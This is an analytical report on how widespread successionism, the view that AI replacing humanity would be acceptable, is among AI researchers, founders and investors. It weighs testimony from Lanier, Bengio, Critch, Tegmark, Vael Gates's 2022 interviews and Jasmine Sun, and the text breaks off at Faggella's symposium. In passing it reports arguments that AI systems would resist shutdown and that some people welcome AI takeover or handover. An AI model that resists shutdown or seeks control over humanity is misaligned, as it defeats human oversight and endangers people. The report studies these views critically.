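# How common are successionist views among AI insiders?

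## What is being counted, and among whom?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity, even if humans die out. Some people who work in AI hold it, and a few have defended it in public. It is harder to tell how many of their colleagues agree. Much of the evidence consists of remarks heard at a party or in an interview, and the people who repeat them don't all mean the same thing by "successionism" or have the same group of people in mind.

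The question became public through a quarrel. In 2015, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Ten years later, David A. Price wrote a *Wall Street Journal* essay about AI's "cheerful apocalyptics", and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relayed passages of it. In an October 2026 post, Musk himself described spreading superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The post had 5.6 million views when Torres (2026) reproduced it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

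### Four positions that sound alike

Counting successionists requires telling them apart from people who hold any of three similar views. The sentences in the last column are invented.

| Position | What the person thinks | What the person might say |
|---|---|---|
| Successionism | It would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, even if humans die out. | "If what comes after us is wiser and happier than we are, I'm at peace with there being no more people." |
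| Indifference | It doesn't matter whether humans or AIs inherit the future. The person is not asking for replacement. | "Humans, machines, whoever's still around in a thousand years. I've got no stake in it." |
| Fatalism | AI will replace humans or take control whatever anyone does. The person does not approve. | "It's coming whether we like it or not, and I don't like it." |
| Handover | Humans should survive, but deliberately give AI lasting authority over society's direction. | "Once we're sure we can trust it, it should run things and we should let it." |

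Supporters of handover are sometimes called handoverists. Their view differs from successionism because humans still exist after the handover.

Successionism is harder to distinguish from indifference. Someone who doesn't mind which of two things happens presumably finds both acceptable, so the indifferent could logically be counted as successionists. But only a successionist has considered a world without people and reached a judgment about it. Real statements are often hard to classify. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism ("e/acc" for short), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." Taken by itself, that is almost a literal statement of indifference. Vox nevertheless counts e/acc among the forces that amplified successionism, on the grounds that its followers want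 to press ahead even at humanity's expense.

Press coverage easily blurs this distinction. Landymore's article about Price's essay, published on the news site Futurism, is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but it opens with the much weaker claim that some of these figures are "actually pretty okay with" humanity's being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. That claim also groups subjugation with extinction, so readers can't tell from it how many people in AI accept human extinction.

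Suppose someone at a party says, "They'll take over from us in the end, and honestly, that's fine." The remark could fit any of the four. "In the end" suggests fatalism. "That's fine" might be a considered judgement that replacement would be acceptable, or it might be a shrug. "Take over" might mean that no people are left, or only that the AIs are in charge and the people are comfortable. People at parties rarely ask the follow-up questions that would settle most of this, such as whether any humans survive and whether the speaker would stop the takeover if they could. A fatalist would stop it, but a successionist who thinks replacement is good would not.

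A remark from a real conversation shows how hard it can be to tell fatalism from support for handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to end up ruling over everyone. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could now stop it from arriving. That view is fatalistic, but he added that this outcome would be much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most. A listener who heard only that last part could easily have counted him as a supporter of handover, and he may partly be one, because people do come round to outcomes they regard as the best still available.

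A researcher from a major AI company made the other remark on a New York hotel balcony in September 2025, after a symposium on the "worthy successor", which is the organiser Daniel Faggella's term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would prefer it to humanity as the shaper of the future. The researcher told the Vox reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that developers had trained the AIs on human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that. He counts as a successionist under the definition in the table, because he accepts extinction and gives a reason for accepting it. He might not qualify under the article's own description of successionists, who believe that people *should* usher in AI as their heir and that holding the machines back is wrong. In the published part of the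 conversation, he didn't say what anyone should do. The table's definition is broader, so it will produce a higher count from the same conversations.

Some critics also find the word too narrow. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points to people who want posthumans to replace our species but picture them as transformed humans rather than AIs.

### Forecasting and approving

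On September 9, 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's team works on making AI systems behave as people intend. CBS News used his estimate in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

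Hubinger's estimate of the probability of extinction is a forecast, and it doesn't show whether Hubinger would welcome that outcome. Hubinger offered it as a warning and, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone who looked forward to a machine takeover would have little reason to complain about that. Helping to build AI while believing that it may well kill everyone doesn't show that someone would welcome extinction either. Whether a person with that belief should stay in the job is a fair question, and Coxon gave one answer to it, but it is a question about risk and about what one person can do from inside a company.

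The same goes for the other estimates in circulation. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, at 10% to 20% for extinction, Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Musk's case is useful because he has made statements bearing on both likelihood and attitude. He gave his number as a danger, and Teslo read his bootloader post as a sign that he had since made peace with the possibility. If that reading is right, his attitude changed a great deal, but he had no need to revise the 20%. A successionist could also have a low forecast, believing that AI has almost no chance of replacing us this century but that it would be wonderful if it did.

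Yet several current definitions do not separate expecting an outcome from endorsing it. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, from October 2025, treats as successionist any set of ideas that frames AI's replacement of humanity as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". This suits Kulveit's purpose of explaining how such ideas spread, since believing that something is inevitable can make it easier to accept. It does not work for counting successionists, because it would include people who think replacement is inevitable but dread it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, similarly introduces handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give control of its future to AI, which groups people who want a handover with people who expect one but oppose it.

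The essay *why i am not a successionist* makes a distinction that any count of successionists needs. It finds it understandable that someone who thought humanity's end was inevitable might take comfort in AIs, at least, continuing to exist, but it objects to people who say we should be happy with human extinction and choose it.

Teslo found that people in San Francisco constantly discuss "p(doom)", their probability of human extinction, and that many put it at 10% or higher. If a high forecast counted as approval, the total would include many safety researchers who chose their jobs to prevent extinction.

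### Which insiders?

In this report, "AI insider" means someone who researches, builds, funds or leads AI. These four groups differ greatly in size, and the social scene around them overlaps with all four.

Authors at the leading machine-learning conferences are the easiest insiders to find, since their names are on their papers. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in top-tier venues, a count that leaves out those who didn't answer. Grace (2025) mentions in *FAQ* having led this survey four times since 2016, and no other group of insiders has a comparable survey record. But conference authors are a different group from the people who build the most powerful systems. They include a professor who publishes on medical imaging, but not an engineer who keeps a giant training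 run going and never writes a paper.

Readers of these stories usually picture technical staff at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their numbers are less certain and change fast. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information dated May 2026, gives that company around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 at an earlier count. That figure includes lawyers and salespeople, so there are fewer technical staff. With growth on that scale, any estimate also soon goes out of date. Someone who left when the company had 300 people and now says "lots of my colleagues thought this" is describing a group that makes up at most a tenth of the present staff.

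Founders and executives are few enough to list. Palazzolo's chart names 64 powerful people at Anthropic, among them its managers, its directors and those who sit on an outside oversight body.

Investors are harder to define and count, because nobody keeps a list of them and the category has no clear boundary. It clearly includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who according to Vox named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", though that doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with them about extinction. But once a lab sells shares to the public, anyone with a brokerage account can invest in it, so a claim about "AI investors" needs to specify roughly how much money a person must have invested to count as one.

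The San Francisco social scene has no clear boundary. It includes lab employees and founders, but also their friends and partners, writers who have just moved to the city, and people who go to the events for the conversation. Some of them are not AI insiders by any definition, yet many of the reports come from this scene. No source gives its size, and it's hard to see how one could without deciding which events count as part of it.

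The prevalence of a view is the share of a group that holds it at a given time, and the whole group is the denominator. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, a round number somewhat above the figure for Anthropic in May. If 1% of them are successionists, that is 50 people. If 10% are, it is 500. The second figure would be startling and the first perhaps wouldn't, but a visitor who goes to the right events could meet a dozen successionists from the lab in either case and come away with the same impression. The share also depends on which group is counted. If the lab has 50 successionists, and all of them are among, say, 250 employees who regularly attend events about the far future of intelligence, they are 1% of the lab but 20% of that smaller group. A guest at those events could truthfully report that "one in five of the lab people I met" thinks this way.

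The share of successionists among researchers and the share among leaders need separate answers. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were successionists and nobody else at the company was. Prevalence among 3,000 employees would be about 0.2%. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives a company made up of those seven people 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The seven would not control everything, because a separate trust can elect a majority of the board, but they would have far more influence than 0.2% suggests. Now suppose instead that 300 ordinary employees held the view and no founder did. Prevalence would be 10%, but none of them would have a founder's vote.

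The employees' views still matter. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 interview, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs carry unusual weight in decisions that may affect a whole civilisation. Researchers choose what to work on and what to object to, and they can leave, as Coxon did. A percentage is the right kind of answer for a group as large as the employees, but it is close to useless for seven founders, since one of them changing their mind would move it by 14 points.

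## What have insiders reported about their colleagues?

Nobody has properly counted how many ordinary researchers and engineers hold successionist views, so the closest thing to evidence is what insiders say about the people they work and socialise with. Four well-known insiders have spoken about their colleagues' views: Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft; Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal and a founder of modern deep learning; Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Only Critch has given a figure for how many of his colleagues are successionists.

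### Common talk, few believers

Lanier first raised the subject almost as an aside, in a New Yorker essay in March 2025. He mentioned a "crazy" idea he had been hearing at AI conferences, that people who have children become too committed to the human species. This falls short of successionism, because someone can think parents are biased towards humans and still want humans to exist.

For his October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, David Price asked Lanier how common such ideas were among AI people. In the passages that Slashdot relays, Lanier said that in his experience these sentiments were a staple of conversation among AI researchers at dinners, parties and anywhere else they got together. He described a feeling that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus", when "clearly what we should do is get out of the way." But he also said that "the number of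 people who hold that belief is small", and that they hold very influential positions. He gave no figure, and Price notes that Lanier does not speak for Microsoft.

Researchers could keep talking about successionism at dinner even if hardly any of them believe in it, because it takes only one person to raise a topic. Suppose 2% of AI researchers are successionists and they attend parties at random. At a party of 30 researchers, the chance that at least one is a successionist is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A guest who goes to two such parties a month would share a room with a successionist about eleven times a year. Even if all the other researchers argued against the view, the guest would still think that everyone in AI talks about it.

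People can discuss successionist views even when no one present holds them. People enjoy arguing about an outrageous position they have heard someone else holds. Lanier thinks the idea is crazy, and he has brought it up in one national publication and discussed it in another.

He may also have had two different beliefs in mind. Price uses "such sentiments" for what researchers say at dinner, which could be anything from grumbling about parents to wanting humanity gone. "That belief", the one few people hold, comes after the much stronger claim that we should get out of the way. Plenty of people might express such sentiments over a drink without accepting that claim. Even "get out of the way" doesn't make clear whether any humans would remain, although Price takes it to mean that AIs would supplant us.

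A small number of believers could also be a large share of a small group, such as the senior people at one company. Lanier's remark about influence suggests he was thinking of senior people, but he didn't name them or their organisations.

Price himself calls this "a niche position in the AI world" but says it "includes influential believers." This is an outside reporter's summary, and he gives no percentage. The position he describes is broader than successionism, because it covers anyone untroubled by the possibility that AIs might eventually push humanity aside, including many people who are merely indifferent. If this broader group is niche, the successionists within it must be too, so his judgement is still useful here. It isn't fully independent of Lanier's, though, because Price asked Lanier how common the view is, and the answer may have influenced his choice of "niche."

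### A fringe with a lot of power

Bengio has made at least three statements about people who would welcome machines taking over, and the later statements describe views closer to successionism.

The earliest account is from autumn 2023, when the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Yoshua Bengio for what became Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio said that a "small minority of people" want AI systems that are smarter than humans and independent from them, with their own interests and self-preservation. People could want this new kind of being without wanting humans to disappear, and Bengio said he didn't know whether the result would be extinction. When Lovely brought up Larry Page's charge of speciesism, Bengio replied that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him the creeps, so he had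 at least one colleague in mind. He thought it should be a crime, as human cloning is, to work towards AI that is designed to have its own self-interest and is able to overpower humans.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio wrote that an AI might want to preserve itself because someone gave it that goal. He said such a person would belong to "a small minority of humans who would welcome AI overlords", perhaps because they value intelligence over humanity. The word "overlords" suggests a handover or conquest more than extinction. Bengio was also describing a minority of all humans, so his claim could be true even if no AI researcher held this view.

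The best-known of the three statements dates from September 2024, when Bengio spoke to CNBC at a summit in Montreal. According to CNBC's write-up, which NBC Philadelphia also ran as *AI systems could 'turn against humans'*, he said that "there are people who might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines" and added, "I mean, it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power". Being happy to see humanity replaced is close to successionism as defined here. But Bengio hedged with "might", and he still spoke only of "people", without saying that they were researchers or that he worked with them.

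Press reports dropped some of those hedges. CNBC's journalists paraphrased Bengio as saying that people with a lot of power "may even want" to see humanity replaced. Futurism then reported him as saying that members of an elite tech "fringe" want AI to replace humans. Bengio had said only that some people might be happy with that outcome, without specifying who they were. Readers who saw only Futurism's version would take the remark as testimony about his peers, but it is weaker evidence than that.

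None of these statements includes a number for how common the views are. Bengio was arguing for guardrails on the grounds that a few people with enough computing power could build something dangerous on purpose, and that argument is about as strong whether those people are 0.01% of the field or 5%.

Bengio seems willing to guess at percentages. In the 2023 interview, Lovely asked him how the machine-learning community saw existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. Bengio laughed as he gave a rough guess that perhaps 0.1% of people used to pay attention to the question and "maybe now it's 5%". Nobody in the interview asked him for a similar guess about how many people want independent machines.

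### More than 1%, maybe 10%

In an October 2024 post about why he had gone into healthcare technology, Critch wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He guessed, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in the field, that more than 1% of AI developers felt this way, and maybe as many as 10%. Many of these colleagues, he wrote, had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

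Critch's testimony is the most direct of the four. He reports what his colleagues told him about their own views, which were successionist in the strong sense. Lanier describes a mood at parties, and Bengio says there may be people who might be happy about AI succession.

Critch is less sure of the percentage. He introduces it with "I think" and puts "maybe" before the 10%. He doesn't say how many hundreds of people he talked to, or how many of them held the view. If he talked to 300, 1% would be three people and 10% would be 30. Three is hard to describe as "many", so the share among the people he spoke to was probably above his low estimate of 1%.

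If the 300 had been a random sample of AI developers, and ten of them had told him humanity should end, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 6%. Critch's range is a good deal wider, as it should be, because his colleagues were not a random sample. He did research in 2015 and 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on controlling advanced AI, and was then at Berkeley. The people he has talked to presumably include many academics and safety researchers, but his percentage is for "AI developers", a term he doesn't define. Some of the conversations may also have been years old by 2024, since he had been working on AI risk since 2012. What someone said in 2016 is poor evidence of what they think now, let alone of what people hired since then think.

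Critch defines successionism as foreseeing and accepting that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes. The time limit makes this narrower than the definition used here, since it leaves out somebody who would be content for AI to replace us in a thousand years. But later in the post he gives a broader description of successionists, as roughly indifferent, or even opposed, to human survival, so his 1% to 10% may include some people who don't mind either way. He also says he has met people who would sacrifice humanity to bring about a transhumanist future, in which people use technology to become something more than human. Whether they want AI to replace humanity depends on how much of a person they expect to remain in whatever comes afterwards.

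The same post contains a second figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Critch expects that 1% to 10% of humans will gradually and willingly tolerate what he calls the dehumanisation of the global economy, in which machines take over enough industries to keep an economy going without people, while the industries that serve people wither. This is a forecast about the whole human population, whereas the first figure was an estimate of what AI developers already thought in 2024. The forecast would cover between 80 million and 800 million people, hardly any of them AI insiders. They would also only have to put up with the process while it went on, which takes much less conviction than telling a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Critch can't have got this range directly from talking to colleagues.

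Critch's argument depends heavily on his forecast. He gave a roughly 35% chance that humanity will lose control of an early general-purpose AI and die out, and another 50% chance of extinction through the slower economic route. He thinks the slower route is likely because he expects the people who tolerate it to keep gaining power along the way. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the harder problem would be getting everyone to agree that extinction was coming. Another reader, looking back at the post, still didn't believe Critch's account of how his plan would help.

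Both objections are about the forecast and the plan, so someone could accept the first in full and still believe that one AI developer in twenty would be fine with extinction. To challenge that estimate, a critic would need to have talked to a few hundred developers too and formed a different impression.

### One man at one party

Tegmark reports the views of one person, Larry Page. Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* contains the account of Page's argument with Musk that later writers have drawn on. In the passages of Price's essay that Slashdot relays, Tegmark remembers Page making a "passionate" case that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that we should let the best minds win.

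The story includes no estimate of how many people in AI agree with Page. It is evidence of only one person's views, and other sources also mention him. Price opens with Page, and Lovely put Page's view to Bengio. The mentions in a book, an essay and an interview therefore count as one example.

As Google's co-founder, Page does fit Lanier's remark about stations of great influence. He clearly approves of digital life, calling it "desirable", and letting the best minds win suggests that he'd accept humans losing. But it's unclear from the quoted passage whether even he assumed that the losers would go on living comfortably somewhere.

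### Insiders who never hear it

If 1% to 10% of developers feel as Critch describes, there should be many insiders who have never knowingly met a colleague who does. Reports from these insiders are hard to find in print, but that doesn't show that such insiders are rare. People with no such encounter have no anecdote to tell, and journalists have little reason to ask them for one.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, comes closest to a contrary report. It describes a position called "Let the Smarter Beings Win", whose supporters accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think it would be good overall if more advanced sentient beings replaced us. According to the paper, most AI researchers don't realise that people with such views exist, even though some of those people are AI researchers themselves. It gives the example of Hugo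 de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings.

The claim about most researchers is not backed by a survey, so it is one more insider's impression. But it does put a rough limit on how many *outspoken* successionists there could have been. Suppose each researcher has heard the views of 50 colleagues on this sort of thing, and that successionists are spread evenly through the field and talk freely. If 10% of researchers were successionists, the chance of knowing none would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and almost every researcher would be aware that such people exist. At 1%, the chance of knowing none would be about 60%, and most researchers could be surprised to hear of them. The result depends heavily on the figure of 50, though. If a typical researcher has heard only ten colleagues talk about the far future, most would still know no successionists even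 if 5% of the field held the view. The calculation also doesn't count successionists who keep quiet.

Bengio told Obsolete that he had come across the idea of existential risk from AI only about a decade earlier, and that in the machine-learning community "it was not a subject." He was talking about the danger of AI, not about people who would welcome being replaced. But his account also suggests that successionist views were rarely discussed, since researchers who never discussed the danger are unlikely to have talked much about whether AI should replace humanity.

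That is hard to reconcile with Lanier's account, in which such talk is common. The dates may explain part of the difference. *AI Risk Skepticism* came out in May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and by 2025 many more researchers believed that machines smarter than people might arrive in their lifetimes. That belief would naturally lead to more talk about what should happen to humanity. But more talk doesn't necessarily mean that more people hold successionist views, and nobody seems to have asked the same group of researchers at both dates.

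The other likely explanation is that they were describing different people, since most AI researchers are not part of the San Francisco social scene. Lanier is famous for his opinions about technology and humanity, so people who meet him at a party are probably more inclined to discuss those subjects than people who talk to a professor of medical imaging.

### The reports side by side

| Report | Group it covers | What the speaker says | Number |
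|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0*, 2017 | Larry Page | Page argued that digital life is a desirable next step | None |
| *AI Risk Skepticism*, May 2021 | AI researchers | Some hold the view; most don't realise that anyone does | None |
| Bengio to Obsolete, autumn 2023 | People in general | A small minority want independent AI smarter than us | None |
| Bengio, on his blog, July 2024 | Humans in general | A small minority would welcome AI overlords | None |
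| Bengio to CNBC, September 2024 | People in general | A fringe "might be happy" to see machines replace humanity, and can have a lot of power | None |
| Critch, October 2024 | AI developers | A surprising number seem okay with causing human extinction | More than 1%, maybe as high as 10% |
| Lanier, in the New Yorker, March 2025 | People at AI conferences | Some say that parents are too committed to the human species | None |
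| Lanier to Price, October 2025 | AI researchers | Such talk is a staple; believers are few and influential | None |
| Price, October 2025 | The AI world | Being untroubled by AI pushing humanity aside is a niche position | None |

Everyone here who comments on how common the view is says that only a minority hold it. Lanier and Price, who wrote about AI insiders in particular, both add that some of the believers are influential, and Bengio warns that the fringe he describes can have a lot of power. If one colleague in ten thought that human extinction was fine, as Critch's upper figure implies, "fringe" and "niche" would be odd words for them, but both would roughly fit 1% or 2%. This is a weak reason to take the lower part of Critch's range more seriously than the top, because Bengio was talking about people in general and Price may have been relying on Lanier.

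## What do interview series and gatherings show?

Lanier, Bengio and Critch were summarising years of private conversations. Readers of an interview series can at least find out how people came to be interviewed and whether anyone asked them about AI replacing humanity. The guests at a symposium are also a sample of sorts, although the organiser decides whom to invite.

### Ninety-seven researchers in 2022

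The biggest and oldest set of interviews dates from February and March 2022, when Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, usually for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. The other five were found through personal recommendations.

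Gates recruited the 92 interviewees with cold emails that offered money and described a study of how productive AI researchers see AI and the future of their field. The emails didn't mention AI safety, which was sensible because an invitation to discuss human extinction would have attracted people who already had strong opinions about it. Gates later recalled that the response rate was usually under 5%, so it probably took more than 1,800 emails to get 92 interviews. Gates thinks the low response rate tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. It is unclear whether such people are more or less likely than their colleagues to accept human extinction.

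Most of the 97 interviewees were academics, many at the start of their careers. Thirty-eight were PhD students, and the average age was about 31. Only 21 worked purely in industry, some of them at companies with fewer than 500 employees, so these interviews are poor evidence about frontier labs.

The interviews also took place months before ChatGPT was released, and Gates used its predecessor GPT-3 to illustrate how far the field had come. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said that humanity would eventually build AI with the mental abilities to do every current job, but only about 23 of them suggested that it might happen within 50 years. A researcher who expects such AI in two centuries has little reason to have formed a view on whether it should replace us.

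Opinions were also unsettled. When Gates wrote to most of the interviewees five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If one conversation could do that, the four years since have presumably changed some minds too.

*Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript named after the interviewee's anonymous code, is a good example of these conversations. Gates first asked a computational neuroscientist about the biggest benefits and risks of AI, and then what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Gates then described a very general AI, one that could run a company or work as a scientist, and asked whether and when we would get there. The neuroscientist didn't much want an AI chief executive, but would be "perfectly happy to see" other kinds of general AI, which they said might not be so different from an ordinary person. Gates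 then asked whether making existing systems bigger would be enough to produce such beings, rather than the natural follow-up question of whether they should live alongside people or replace them.

In the second half of the script, Gates put two arguments about danger to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous". The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, which is also dangerous. Gates also asked whether the interviewees had heard of AI safety and what might lead them to work on it. The neuroscientist said afterwards that it was nice to talk about long-term effects that don't come up in daily work, which fits the 2021 claim that most researchers didn't know successionists existed.

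None of the standard questions covered whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A successionist would have had to raise the subject unprompted, perhaps by agreeing that a machine would resist being switched off and adding that it would have a right to do so.

Even then, the remark could easily have been lost when Gates and an assistant sorted the replies. They labeled common answers in the transcripts, but the assistant did most of this work and Gates didn't systematically check it. For the main comparisons, they put everyone who had ever called an argument valid in one group and everyone else who had answered in another. Fifty-five people accepted the shutdown argument at some point and 36 never did. A successionist who agreed with everything in it except the word "dangerous" could have ended up among the 36. That group also includes people with much more ordinary objections.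 The most common were that nobody would design a system that way and that humans would be monitoring it.

The main results contain no count of people who thought replacement would be fine. For comments outside the questions, the published list includes everything that at least three people mentioned. Six people, for example, alluded to a thought experiment about an AI that wrecks the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Approval of replacement isn't on the list, but one or two people could have expressed it without it being listed. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) is a later interactive guide built around the arguments people raised most often in these interviews, and none of its five main chapters is about whether replacement would be acceptable.

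This is a missed opportunity, because 97 people would have been enough to learn something if they had been a random sample of researchers and Gates had asked each of them whether they were a successionist. If 10% of researchers were successionists, which is the top of Critch's range for developers, about ten would have said yes, and the chance of finding none would have been roughly 1 in 27,000. If the true share were 1%, that chance would have been 38%. Without a count, either share is possible.

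Researchers could still look for unprompted remarks in the anonymised transcripts that 83 of the interviewees agreed to let Gates share, but deciding which remarks to count would be difficult. For example, someone coding the transcripts quickly might well classify David Duvenaud as a successionist. Duvenaud is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto and one of the few interviewees who let Gates publish under their own names. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Gates asks how likely it is that we'll have a great future, and Duvenaud replies that "whatever future thing takes over" will be having a great time. He expects these beings to live on computers and not to be very human by most measures. He also calls himself a transhumanist and says he'd love to be part of a planet-sized computer brain someday.

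Other parts of the same interview suggest the opposite. Duvenaud says that people alive today will find it very hard to preserve their values, and that a lot of what we care about will be lost when minds move onto computers. He compares us to our ancestors of a century ago, who would be shocked by how we live. He says people can be relaxed about what their descendants become, but only to some extent. Later he predicts that we will probably be "horrified by the future" and that this is the best we can hope for, because some of the billions of people on Earth will find any possible future horrifying. He is mainly trying to avoid worse outcomes, such as torture or a permanent dictatorship like North Korea's. He had also spent hundreds of hours on AI safety research.

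Of the four positions in this report, fatalism probably fits him best, though his hopes for the planet-sized brain don't quite match it. Another reader of the same 12 pages might classify him differently. Two people coding all the transcripts separately would probably disagree about several remarks like these, and because the total might be only three or four, a couple of disagreements would change the answer substantially.

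Gates's reaction at one point also made Duvenaud wonder whether he was an outlier. At the end, he said his biggest takeaway from the interview was how uncertain he was that his views were mainstream among people working on AI safety. He had spent hundreds of hours thinking about the distant future, but had not had many long conversations about it. That someone so involved can't tell how common his own views are is a reason to be careful with insiders' estimates of how common other people's are.

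### What people told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents the culture of AI in San Francisco, has spoken to people much closer to the frontier labs, and much more recently. In June 2026 she described her work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She had been having hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the labs about their broad views on AI and how optimistic they were. Some were strangers, but others were friends or acquaintances, so people who move in her circles were presumably more likely to be included.

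She asked the researchers what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old who was getting Bs at school. She said almost all of them had no idea. She also asked why they were building AI, since many of them expected it to eliminate huge numbers of jobs and it wasn't unusual for them to see perhaps a 10% chance of it killing everybody.

That question would have given a successionist an obvious chance to say so, since believing that AIs deserve the future more than we do is a very good reason to build them. But the most common answer Sun heard was that if we get AI right, it will cure diseases, make everything cheaper and leave people free to spend time with their families and communities. A researcher who hopes for that wants humans to be around to enjoy it. Many others were fatalistic about the technology. They thought somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway, so they might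 as well help it go better and secure a financial stake for themselves.

These answers are evidence against successionism being a common motive in the labs. They don't rule out a small minority of successionists, especially since someone might hide such a view from a journalist even off the record.

The remarks that have attracted attention came from casual conversation, outside the hour-long interviews. At a conference workshop, a man told Sun that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after human-level AI arrived, but that he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By monkeys he meant humans, and Sun understood him to think that superintelligent AIs would be more deserving than people and that preserving a future for them was more important.

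Sun heard the other remark on a walk with someone she described as very influential in the AI scene. They were discussing what people would do once machines had taken over all the work. He imagined everyone wearing virtual-reality headsets and watching "perfectly personalised AI slop", with no power over society but quite content. She asked whether that was really the world we wanted. They argued, and he told her he was a lot more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

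In the remarks Sun repeated, neither man said that humans should die out, or that he wouldn't mind if they did. The man at the workshop objected to humans staying in charge of governments and companies, so he at least supported a handover. He may also be a successionist, if he thinks AIs have a better claim to the future. The man on the walk sounds indifferent, but the people in his scenario are alive and fairly comfortable. Sun didn't say that either man worked for a lab, so neither can be counted with certainty as a successionist at a frontier lab.

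Sun calls such views "successionist-lite", a label she applies to people who are indifferent to AIs making most of society's decisions, or would even prefer it. She called these views "more niche" than the optimism and fatalism she had found among lab researchers, and said she didn't think they were a majority or common belief within the labs. Strict successionism should be rarer still, since her label also covers people who don't mind who is in charge and people who want AIs in charge of a world that still has humans in it.

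Her judgement deserves more weight than most impressions because she has talked at length to the people it concerns. She also finds these views worrying, so if anything she had a reason to make them sound more widespread. But her judgement is still vague, because a view held by 2% of lab researchers would not be common, and many people would say the same of 10%.

The podcast's host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that people who say such things might just be posturing or making edgy jokes. Sun thought that was fair, and said she tried to allow for hyperbole in her reporting. But she defended paying attention to the jokes, citing the "permanent underclass", a Silicon Valley meme about people without a stake in AI being stuck at the bottom of society for good. She said most people don't literally believe in it, but she had met many young workers who tried to get jobs at AI labs because they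 feared ending up in it. A friend doing an AI PhD at Berkeley had told her that about half of her cohort were graduating early to work for the labs.

In that case, Sun could point to what people did as well as what they said. That would be much harder for successionism. A researcher who hopes that AI will succeed us may work at the same company, and train the same model, as one who hopes it will cure cancer, so no one could tell them apart by their choice of employer or their daily work.

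The published summary of the episode makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of conversation. Qureshi first describes AI researchers' motives for building the technology, then adds that "a few go even further" and hope for a world run by machines. Someone who read only the summary might assume that these few were lab researchers who told Sun this in interviews.

### The guests in New York

Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Wired covered a similar event he held in San Francisco earlier that year. He also interviews people about the worthy successor idea.

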